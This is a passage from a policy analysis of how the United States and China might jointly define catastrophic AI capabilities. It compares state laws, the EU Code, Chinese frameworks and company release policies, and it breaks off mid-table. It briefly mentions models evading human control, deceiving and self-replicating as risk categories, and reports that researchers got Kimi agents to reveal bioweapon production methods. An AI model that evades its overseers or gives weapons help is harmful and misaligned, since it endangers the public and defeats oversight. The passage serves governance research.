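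Only the state can bind every Chinese developer, and it has not yet made the necessary rules. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a finding by the American research firm SemiAnalysis that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks according to what a model can do. Open-weight releases have been regulated even less. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* explains that Chinese regulation has mostly covered public online services inside the country, while companies treated the weights they posted on international platforms as research tools. Even if the Chinese government agreed to a definition, no existing rule would require a developer such as DeepSeek to test its models against it.

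This may change. Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The authorities have also started to build a safety benchmark for Chinese models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes its focus as data leaks and hallucinations, which are far less severe than mass death.

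### What the companies have promised and done

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu did not, and the commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

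In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with close ties to the government. Their promises included testing their models for weaknesses and employing staff responsible for safety. More Chinese companies signed these commitments than the Seoul ones, but they were less demanding, since a company could meet them without setting a threshold or holding back a model.

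For a long time the companies published few safety results. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%). Only nine of those models had results available by launch. Many of the 857 were presumably small or specialised, since nine companies can't have produced that many frontier models. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

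Some companies may have tested in private. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of its scope. It also cited experts who thought Chinese companies kept such results confidential to avoid damaging market confidence.

Several companies have become more open since SemiAnalysis stopped counting. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke lists most of the steps shown in the table below. Some details come from The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* and Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*.

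| Company | Recent steps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model's tests and risks, with outside evaluations by Alice and Fangcun AI; filtered offensive hacking material out of the training data | Hy4 is open-weight, so users could train it on the missing material |
| DeepSeek | Paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro; published a release policy in December | DeepSeek itself judges whether a model is safe enough to publish |
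| Zhipu | Reviewed security before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages; worked with Concordia AI on risk testing | Staging delays a release but can't reverse it |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro; began a review after researchers got Kimi agents to reveal how to produce biological weapons | Reducing cyber skill does nothing about the biological problem |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its latest flagship; kept a more powerful version closed | Keeping a model closed can be a commercial choice too |
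| Xiaomi | None in Thorbecke's account | Whether it tests for these dangers at all |

The outside tests are more convincing than the companies' own statements. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and did not design the tests or review, revise or veto the findings. Some of the results were embarrassing for DeepSeek, which suggests that these terms were followed. Still, the testers reached the model only through its public interface, and the report on the August version came out in late November, too late to affect the release. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes a more independent evaluation, in which Fangcun AI tested another DeepSeek model without funding or special access from the company.

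### DeepSeek's rule for publishing weights

Open weights are a particular problem for any agreement because a developer can't recall them. If a company discovers that its model helps people attack power grids, it can quickly change the filters on its online service, but it can only publish a warning about copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek's December policy is the most detailed Chinese attempt to deal with this. The company approves online services and open-weight releases separately. Before publishing weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect its own website. It then sorts the model into one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

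- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse it against its red lines, reduce the risks, and get approval from an internal ethics committee of at least seven people.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can't publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) puts it.

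These tiers are relative to the models other developers have already published. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is worryingly good at hacking, but Moonshot has just published an even better one. DeepSeek's model now falls into L1 for cyberattacks and needs no red-line analysis, even though its abilities haven't changed. One careless developer could therefore weaken the requirements for every company with a rule like this. That is a strong reason to include all the developers near the open-weight frontier, not just the two or three with the best safety teams.

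American decisions also affect the tiers. According to ChinaTechNews, the comparison for L3 is with leading closed models that customers can use through an API. On a literal reading, DeepSeek's rule would become stricter if American companies withheld their most dangerous models, because the best available closed model would be weaker and DeepSeek's model would reach L3 sooner.

The policy is still self-imposed. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had followed the policy.

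Brookings argued in July that Washington should not use the dialogue to press China to restrict open models. Chinese officials would see this as a disguised attempt to hold their industry back, and the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan praises open models for their "geostrategic value". This is a good argument against demanding a ban, but since then DeepSeek has accepted that some weights should stay private and Alibaba has kept its more powerful model closed. American negotiators could now ask for a separate test, without filters, before any release of weights, which a Chinese company has already put in writing.

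### How long American restraint would last

The main argument for including Chinese developers is that they are only a few months behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both estimates are shorter than the eight months McGuire gives for China as a whole.

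Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was withholding Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. If every American company had withheld models of that ability and Chinese companies had carried on as before, an open-weight model of the same ability would, by these numbers, have been due between early August and early November, or in early December on McGuire's figure.

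Defenders would have less time than that. If they needed two months to organise and get access, a four-month lag would leave them two months to find and repair the flaws. A Chinese commitment to withhold the same capability would extend this period until a developer outside the agreement caught up. The extension could be long if the next developer is far behind, or zero if the agreement leaves out a company such as Xiaomi.

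This calculation is rough, because a gap on benchmarks is an imperfect guide to danger. The lag is usually an average over many skills, while a threshold concerns one. Tencent, for example, admits that Hy4 trails the best closed models in research-level mathematics, long coding tasks and model self-improvement, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. That is little evidence of how close Hy4 is to those models in biology. Tencent also chose to filter offensive hacking material out of Hy4's training, so a low cyber score may partly reflect that choice rather than the limit of what its engineers could build. Another company could soon train a model without that filter.

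Public rankings also leave out models that companies don't release. The best American system may therefore be further ahead than the published lag suggests, and withholding it may lengthen the lag, because competitors can't learn from it without access.

A weaker model is also not always less risky, because a criminal might get more help from a fairly good model that answers every question than from an excellent one that refuses. Concordia AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in every dangerous area it tested, but warned that weak protection against attempts to bypass its safeguards could still make it risky to deploy.

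Four to seven months is therefore an estimate of how long one-sided restraint might last, and not a schedule.

### What exclusion meant in Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded to Mythos's abilities by setting up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. By July it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. According to Brookings, it included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

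Chinese organisations could still benefit from Glasswing indirectly. When a participant publishes a fix for a widely used program, users in China can install it too. But nobody in the project had a reason to search for flaws in Chinese banking software or factory controls, and Chinese defenders got no head start on attackers.

Exclusion also affects the definition, because Chinese officials can't check what Mythos does. If Washington proposed "as capable as Mythos" as a threshold, Beijing would have to rely on statements by an American company that wants tighter controls on China. It would probably refuse, and a Chinese negotiator who accepted would have trouble defending the decision at home.

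Excluding China was still reasonable. A model that finds unknown flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic could not have known what a Chinese institution would do with the results. The American government later went much further than Anthropic, restricting foreign access on 12 June to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with safeguards against sensitive cyber and biology questions. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5, but by mid-July only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5, which excluded allies as well. Triolo calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive".

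### Objections to including the companies

Many American worries about Chinese companies are about access to American models. A company with access to Mythos could use it to improve its own models, or pass it to the security services. But a company can help define a dangerous model without that access. Zhipu could comment on a draft definition, run agreed tests on its own models, and report the results to the Chinese government, while Anthropic did the same in the United States. Neither would see the other's weights or query the other's model.

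That leaves Sheehan's worry that a test can reveal dangerous knowledge. To limit that risk, the companies could agree on the kinds of task and the scoring rules, and each side could write its own questions.

Critics also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Ynet reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fake accounts to collect conversations with its Claude model for distillation. Anthropic is a competitor, but it can see its own account records. If the accusation is true, it is a good reason to refuse DeepSeek access to unreleased models and to police accounts more carefully, but not to exclude the company from work on the definition, because reading a list of dangerous capabilities doesn't help anyone distil a model. Distillation even strengthens the case for including DeepSeek,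 since the copy may gain the original's abilities without its refusals.

Military ties are harder to deal with. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, and the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies. Both companies rejected the claims. American intelligence says that DeepSeek is subject to direction and monitoring by the Communist Party, according to Ynet. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* describes how Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the DeepSeek app or barred it from government devices, but these bans are weaker evidence of military ties because the governments were responding to how the app handled data.

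American officials should assume that anything they tell these companies will reach the Chinese state, but the state is the other party to these talks and would see the draft anyway. American export restrictions don't apply to published information, so Zhipu could comment on a public draft without a licence. A rule against companies with military connections would exclude some of the developers whose models matter most. It would also be awkward for the American side, since American developers have held Pentagon contracts.

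Companies can describe and test the models they sell, but they probably can't speak for systems that the People's Liberation Army builds or adapts for itself. Their participation would not restrain those systems.

### Where they could meet

No existing forum has the right members, the technical knowledge and the power to bind anyone.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it could add | Main weakness |
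|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies from the United States and other countries; began without China | Shared test methods | Chinese developers have no reason to follow them |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 36 other countries, mostly in the Global South | Support beyond the two powers | Washington would see it as China's forum |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Independent experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | An accepted summary of the evidence | Too broad to settle thresholds quickly, and Washington distrusts it |
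| Company-to-company talks | Whichever developers agree to come | Knowledge of real models and release decisions | Any company can leave |
| Track 2 talks | Chinese and American experts | Draft wording, with little political risk | No authority to adopt it |

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members, and membership soon grew to 37. An editorial in The Standard compares the organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, to Cold War blocs, but notes that Pax Silica is non-binding and that Kazakhstan belongs to both. The new organisation might help to spread a finished definition, but the Americans would probably stay away if Chinese officials insisted on drafting it there.

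The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, so it could help settle factual disputes, such as whether models help beginners in a biology laboratory, but it could not decide how much help is too much.

Companies could move faster. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation, and Thorbecke thinks researchers and companies could share safety information without a treaty. Recent American efforts have not made this easier. In September, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for developers to moderate their pace. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily compared their proposed coordination to "a club whose membership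 rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The complaint was self-serving, but it matches Cai's objection to frameworks that the United States defines alone.

Track 2 talks have the best record on terminology. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019 and produced three reports on AI terms. A similar group could write the first draft of the definition with people from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It should then ask for comments from every developer with a model near the open-weight frontier. Choosing developers by their models rather than from a fixed list would include Xiaomi now and any little-known company that reaches that level later.

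The two governments would still have to adopt the text in their own dialogue. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would have to sign it, and the ministries that regulate AI would have to require testing before companies publish model weights, including on foreign platforms.

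## Comparing the definitions each side already uses

People drafting a shared definition can start from existing texts. Three American states have written almost the same definition of catastrophic risk into law. The European Union's code of practice names four dangers that developers of the most capable models should assess, and Chinese institutions have published two frameworks that cover many of the same dangers. Neither Congress nor China's legislature has passed a law that defines a catastrophic capability, so none of these texts is the negotiating position of either government.

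### One definition in three American states

The model for the three state laws is the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

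- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law tend to leave out injuries. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for example, mentions more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Under the law's wording, an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would also meet the threshold.

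California's definition treats human involvement inconsistently across the three kinds of conduct. It covers a biological attack even if a person is fully in charge, because what counts is the help the model gave, but it covers a cyberattack only if no human was meaningfully supervising the model. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a port's computers, a gang member approves each step, and the attack destroys $1.2 billion of property. That would not meet the definition unless the model had also escaped someone's control. Bessent has talked most about criminals with powerful models, so an American negotiator who copied SB 53 would leave out many of the cases that worry the Treasury.

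The damage figure is also imprecise, because SB 53 counts tangible and intangible property but doesn't settle whether lost production is a loss of property. If an attack stopped much of Chinese manufacturing for a month, most of the cost would be lost production, and the damage to machines might be small. A bilateral text that set a damage threshold in money would have to specify which losses count.

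California also excludes some risks, including those from information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source "other than a foundation model". This is a rough test of uplift. Because of the quoted phrase, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that someone else's open-weight model already gives the same answer. DeepSeek's release tiers, by contrast, allow that kind of comparison.

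Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. That makes sense in a state law, because California can't regulate the Pentagon. But Chinese officials would be very unlikely to sign a text that exempted American agencies but not their own, so a shared version would have to exempt both governments or neither.

The largest gap concerns capability. SB 53 defines the harm but leaves companies to decide how capable a model must be before it risks causing that harm. The definition's only phrase about capability is "expert-level", which the law doesn't define. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use, but two companies could set very different thresholds and both comply.

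SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but it does require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Releasing such a model would therefore violate SB 53 only if the developer's framework had promised to hold it back.

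### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. It used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) replaced that definition with California's (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

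The figure for deaths therefore fell by half in about three months. Legislators seem to have lowered it to match California, as no one had found that AI was likely to kill 50 people at a time rather than 100. The figure is a convention, and the two governments could choose another as long as they both used it. The change in developers' duties matters more. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not.

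The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the law, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Without that rule, a modest cyberattack on a large listed company could pass the billion-dollar damage threshold because investors panicked.

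The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and it has no exemption for foreign companies. Alibaba and Tencent each earn far more than $500 million a year. On a plain reading, if either offered a large enough model in New York after the law takes effect in January 2027, it would have to publish a framework based on the American definition.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's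 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the two definitions as "virtually identical". The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but the bill doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer set its thresholds too high.

### Why the computing line would miss some Chinese models

All three states apply their laws only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

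6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute was about one-thirtieth of the American threshold, though V3 was among the best open-weight models of its day. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may be above the threshold. But Chinese laboratories are known for efficient training, so a definition that relied on training compute would tend to miss the models that American officials most want it to include.

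California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state must review its definition of a frontier model by January 2027 and every year after that. Officials have to consider international standards, how simple the definition is to apply, whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify that it is. These criteria are sensible for a US-China text too. The review doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay until the legislature changes them.

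### Europe's four systemic risks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers use it to show that they meet binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. DeepSeek's V3 would have been below that threshold as well.

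Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes these risks more broadly than SB 53 does. Its CBRN risk includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors as well as increasing the damage they could do. Its cyber offence risk doesn't require the AI to act without human supervision, so it would cover the gang that attacked the port.

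The list is also open-ended, because developers have to look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. An open-ended list suits a regulator who wants companies to consider a wide range of risks, but it would suit a bilateral agreement much less, because either government could add a danger that the other had never accepted.

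The Code does not specify how many deaths make a risk systemic. Each developer that signs it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model, and decides whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it. The Code is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because developers commit to keeping risks acceptable as well as disclosing them. But each developer still chooses what is acceptable, which is a familiar weakness.

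Numbers appear in the rules on incidents. The version of the Code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces sets a deadline for each kind of harm that involves a signatory's model:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

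A single death is enough to require a report, which is far below any threshold the American states call catastrophic. The United States and China would not want to use their incident channel for every death, but they could borrow the practice of setting deadlines by type of harm, since an attack on a power grid can be reported long before anyone knows how many people died or how much the damage cost.

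The Code exempts a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief could get a better model for free. But copying the exemption into a definition of danger would be risky, because the definition would then have the same flaw as DeepSeek's tiers.

### China's official framework

The main Chinese government text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is advisory. The standards body TC260 published it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, on 15 September 2025, two weeks before California enacted SB 53. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as a governance "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for later rules, and the new version is the same kind of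 framework.

The document still has considerable official weight. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the work, and the National Computer Network Emergency Response Center led it, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Companies and research organisations helped, according to Lin's state newspaper article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). A Chinese negotiator could therefore use the document's wording without asking superiors to accept a foreign idea.

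The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the framework perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern AI model gives it knowledge with dangerous uses. The framework covers nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and warns that extremists and terrorists could get knowledge about them through systems that look up documents while they answer. One of its remedies is to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. It also discusses loss of human control over advanced AI.

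It contains no threshold like SB 53's 50 people or $1 billion. It suggests grading risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where the AI is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. This is a reasonable way to rank applications but a poor measure of catastrophic capability. On scale, a customer-service system with a hundred million users would rank high even if it couldn't help anyone make a pathogen, and above a model that could guide a beginner through making a virus but might have only a few hundred users.

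China's binding rules on AI cover catastrophic capabilities less than the advice does. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and mostly govern what those services may generate. TC260's technical requirements for such services, published in 2024, list 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A short passage on long-term dangers in the same document recommends caution about systems that could deceive people or copy themselves, and attention to the use of AI in making malicious software and biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test or threshold.

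An amendment in force since January 2026 added AI to China's Cybersecurity Law for the first time. It calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not define or rank them. TC260's guidance of September 2026 went further on deception and resistance to shutdown, but it is also guidance rather than law. The planned legislation on the full life cycle of AI could define these risks in law, and its drafters would be the obvious people to consult about a joint definition.

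### The Shanghai framework and its coloured lines

The Chinese text closest to a set of thresholds is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025. DeepSeek's release policy refers to the later version 2.0.

The 2025 edition sets two lines for each danger. A red line is an intolerable threshold, and a yellow line is an early warning below it. Together they create three zones:

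- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and should control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The developer places a model in a zone based on its test scores, where people will use it, and who might misuse it. A model that can write malicious code is a greater danger with open internet access and anonymous users than inside a closed laboratory network. Considering these conditions gives a more realistic picture of the risk but makes comparison harder. Chinese and American testers could get identical scores from the same model and put it in different zones because they made different assumptions about its users.

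A bilateral text could avoid some of that trouble by tying the yellow line to capability alone, which testers can measure, and leaving the setting and the likely users for a later decision about safeguards. An early warning is also easier to agree on than a ban, because a government can admit that one of its companies has crossed a yellow line without admitting to any wrongdoing.

The framework's subjects are close to Europe's. It covers cyberattack, biological and chemical danger, persuasion and manipulation, and several forms of loss of control, including deception and self-replication. DeepSeek's four categories nearly match the EU Code's four but omit radiological and nuclear weapons. So at least one leading Chinese company already sorts the dangers much as European regulators do, whereas the American states leave out manipulation.

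### The texts side by side

| Text | Legal force | Risk domains | Measure of harm | Measure of capability | Duty triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law in force | CBRN weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Expert-level" help with weapons; otherwise the developer's own thresholds | Publish a framework and risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days |
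| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law from January 2027 | As California | As California, but lost share value doesn't count | As California | As California, but report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | As California | As California | As California | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; helps to show compliance with binding law | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies | No figure | The developer's own criteria | Keep risks acceptable and decide whether to proceed; report incidents within 2–15 days |
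| Framework 2.0 | Advice | CBRN and missile weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; content; jobs and others | Five grades, with no casualty figure | "Intelligence" of the system, as one of three grading factors | None; suggests remedies |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Advice; a developer can adopt it | Cyberattack; biological and chemical; manipulation; loss of control | Intolerable outcomes, described by scenario | Yellow and red lines, read together with setting and likely users | Yellow: stronger safeguards. Red: suspend |

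Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control appear in every row. A joint statement that named only these dangers would contradict none of the texts, and Chinese and American officials could each point to a document of their own that already names them. This gives the two sides common ground, but only on which subjects to list.

The rest of the table is less encouraging, because no government has yet written a text that sets a level of capability and requires developers to stop there. Only the American laws put a number on harm, and they don't put one on capability. The Shanghai framework has the most developed capability thresholds, but it isn't binding. The laws that carry fines let developers sell a dangerous model after disclosure, while the document that calls for suspension is voluntary.

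In every row, the developer also makes the first judgement about its own model. Illinois adds an auditor and the EU has its AI Office, but neither the auditor nor the Office sets the threshold. A US-China definition that relied on each company's criteria would vary from company to company.

Chinese officials would find a casualty threshold familiar, because the state already classifies disasters this way. The State Council's 2007 rules on workplace accidents put an accident in the worst class if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes at least 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million) in direct losses. The death threshold is not far from California's, but the loss threshold is about seventy times lower. The Chinese rules also set separate thresholds for deaths and injuries, whereas California's SB 53 combines them. The two governments would have to settle these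 details.

### Words that don't match

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" when talking about accidents and system failures, and "security" when talking about enemies and thieves. The Chinese titles of the AI Safety Governance Framework and the Cybersecurity Law both contain *anquan*, and translators choose the English word from context. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, which signalled a new emphasis to English readers, but the usual Chinese translation of the name stayed the same.

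The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", can help diplomats sign a promise that they understand differently, but it is much less useful to anyone who has to apply a definition. If the English text of an agreement covers "AI safety incidents", an American official might leave out the theft of model weights as a security matter, while the Chinese text would include it. A drafter can avoid the problem by describing each event instead of relying on either word. For example, the text could refer to an attack by a person using a model, or an action that a model takes against its operator's instructions.

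The ambiguity in "loss of control" is harder to notice. In SB 53 and the EU Code, the phrase refers to a model escaping human control. Framework 2.0 uses it in that sense too, but it also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons, in the translation that the Carnegie Endowment quotes. Here the concern is terrorists obtaining that knowledge, which Americans would call proliferation or misuse. Two delegations could agree to prevent loss of control and later find that one meant models escaping human control and the other meant weapons knowledge reaching terrorists.

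Chinese documents also tend to list catastrophic misuse alongside content control and social stability. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Framework 2.0 keeps the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on the risks of information content, alongside its new material on weapons and jobs. An American reader might take the weapons passage less seriously because it appears with content control, or suspect that any shared definition would eventually cover political speech. But the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* also mentions illegal, false or discriminatory content in the same discussion of systemic risk as CBRN weapons and loss of control. The American state laws are unusual in keeping their lists short.

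### How far the experts' glossary has got

The Track 2 talks between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution were meant to help with problems like these. Their three reports on AI terms are the closest thing to a common glossary. Xiao and colleagues make the modest and probably fair claim that the talks deepened mutual understanding on key issues.

No official text appears to have taken a definition from that work. The September agreements don't even use the same name for the technology. The participants don't treat the work as finished, either. In May 2026 Xiao Qian included "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" among the things the two countries should do next, according to AI Safety in China. CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), a podcast with experts from three Chinese institutions who had taken part in Track 2 talks, also covered shared terminology.

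The experts could now be most useful by moving from general vocabulary to the few phrases on which a threshold would depend. Two of these, "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight", come from American law and would be hard to translate. It is unclear whether an expert is someone with a doctorate or someone who has made the weapon in question, and whether a person who approves a hundred actions at once exercises oversight. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, proposes joint work on classifying and assessing risks in tiers that a wider range of countries could accept. Agreed examples for each tier would probably help that work more than another set of abstract definitions.

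### An earlier comparison and what has changed since

The most systematic comparison of Chinese and American texts is *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues. They read more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in their original languages. They compared the documents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, and looked for agreement about both the risks and how to govern them.

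They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Both countries' documents expressed concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems, supported involving many kinds of stakeholders, and described a role for AI in improving safety. These are good subjects for a first meeting, but they are not closely related to biological weapons, and a government can support transparency and reliability without limiting any model.

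Such a study can show whether two sets of documents discuss the same subjects, but not whether the two sides would draw a line in the same place. California and Shanghai AI Laboratory are both concerned about biological weapons, so a comparison by subject would record a match, even though California asks for disclosure and Shanghai AI Laboratory asks for suspension.

Almost every text in the table above is newer than the study. The EU Code and the Shanghai framework came out in July 2025, and Framework 2.0 and SB 53 followed in September. New York and Illinois then adopted California's definition, and DeepSeek tied its decisions about publishing weights to red-line categories from Shanghai. A repeat of the comparison today would almost certainly find more agreement on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control than the 2025 study could.

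Comparing the definitions would require care with language. A search of English translations would match Framework 2.0's warning about uncontrolled weapons knowledge with California's rule on models that evade control, though the two describe different dangers and call for different safeguards.

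## Choosing the form of a shared definition

Chinese and American documents already name many of the same dangers, so the next choice is what kind of text should describe them. Weapons agreements have mostly banned a purpose, listed dangerous items, set a numerical limit, or stated only a general principle. Each form has missed things its drafters wanted to stop, and some forms depend on physical facts that don't hold for software.

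### What a usable definition must contain

A usable definition needs six parts: the harm, the people the model helps, what they could do without AI, whether testers switch the safeguards off, the evidence that counts, and the duty that follows. One long sentence can hold them all:

> A developer must keep a model's weights private and inform its own government if tests that both governments accept show that the model, with its safeguards off, gives people without specialist training much more help than search engines and textbooks do in making a weapon that could kill more than 50 people.

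The wording is illustrative, and the figure of 50 comes from California's law. Shorter drafts are easier to negotiate, but each one below leaves out a part an official would need.

| Part left out | Draft text | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
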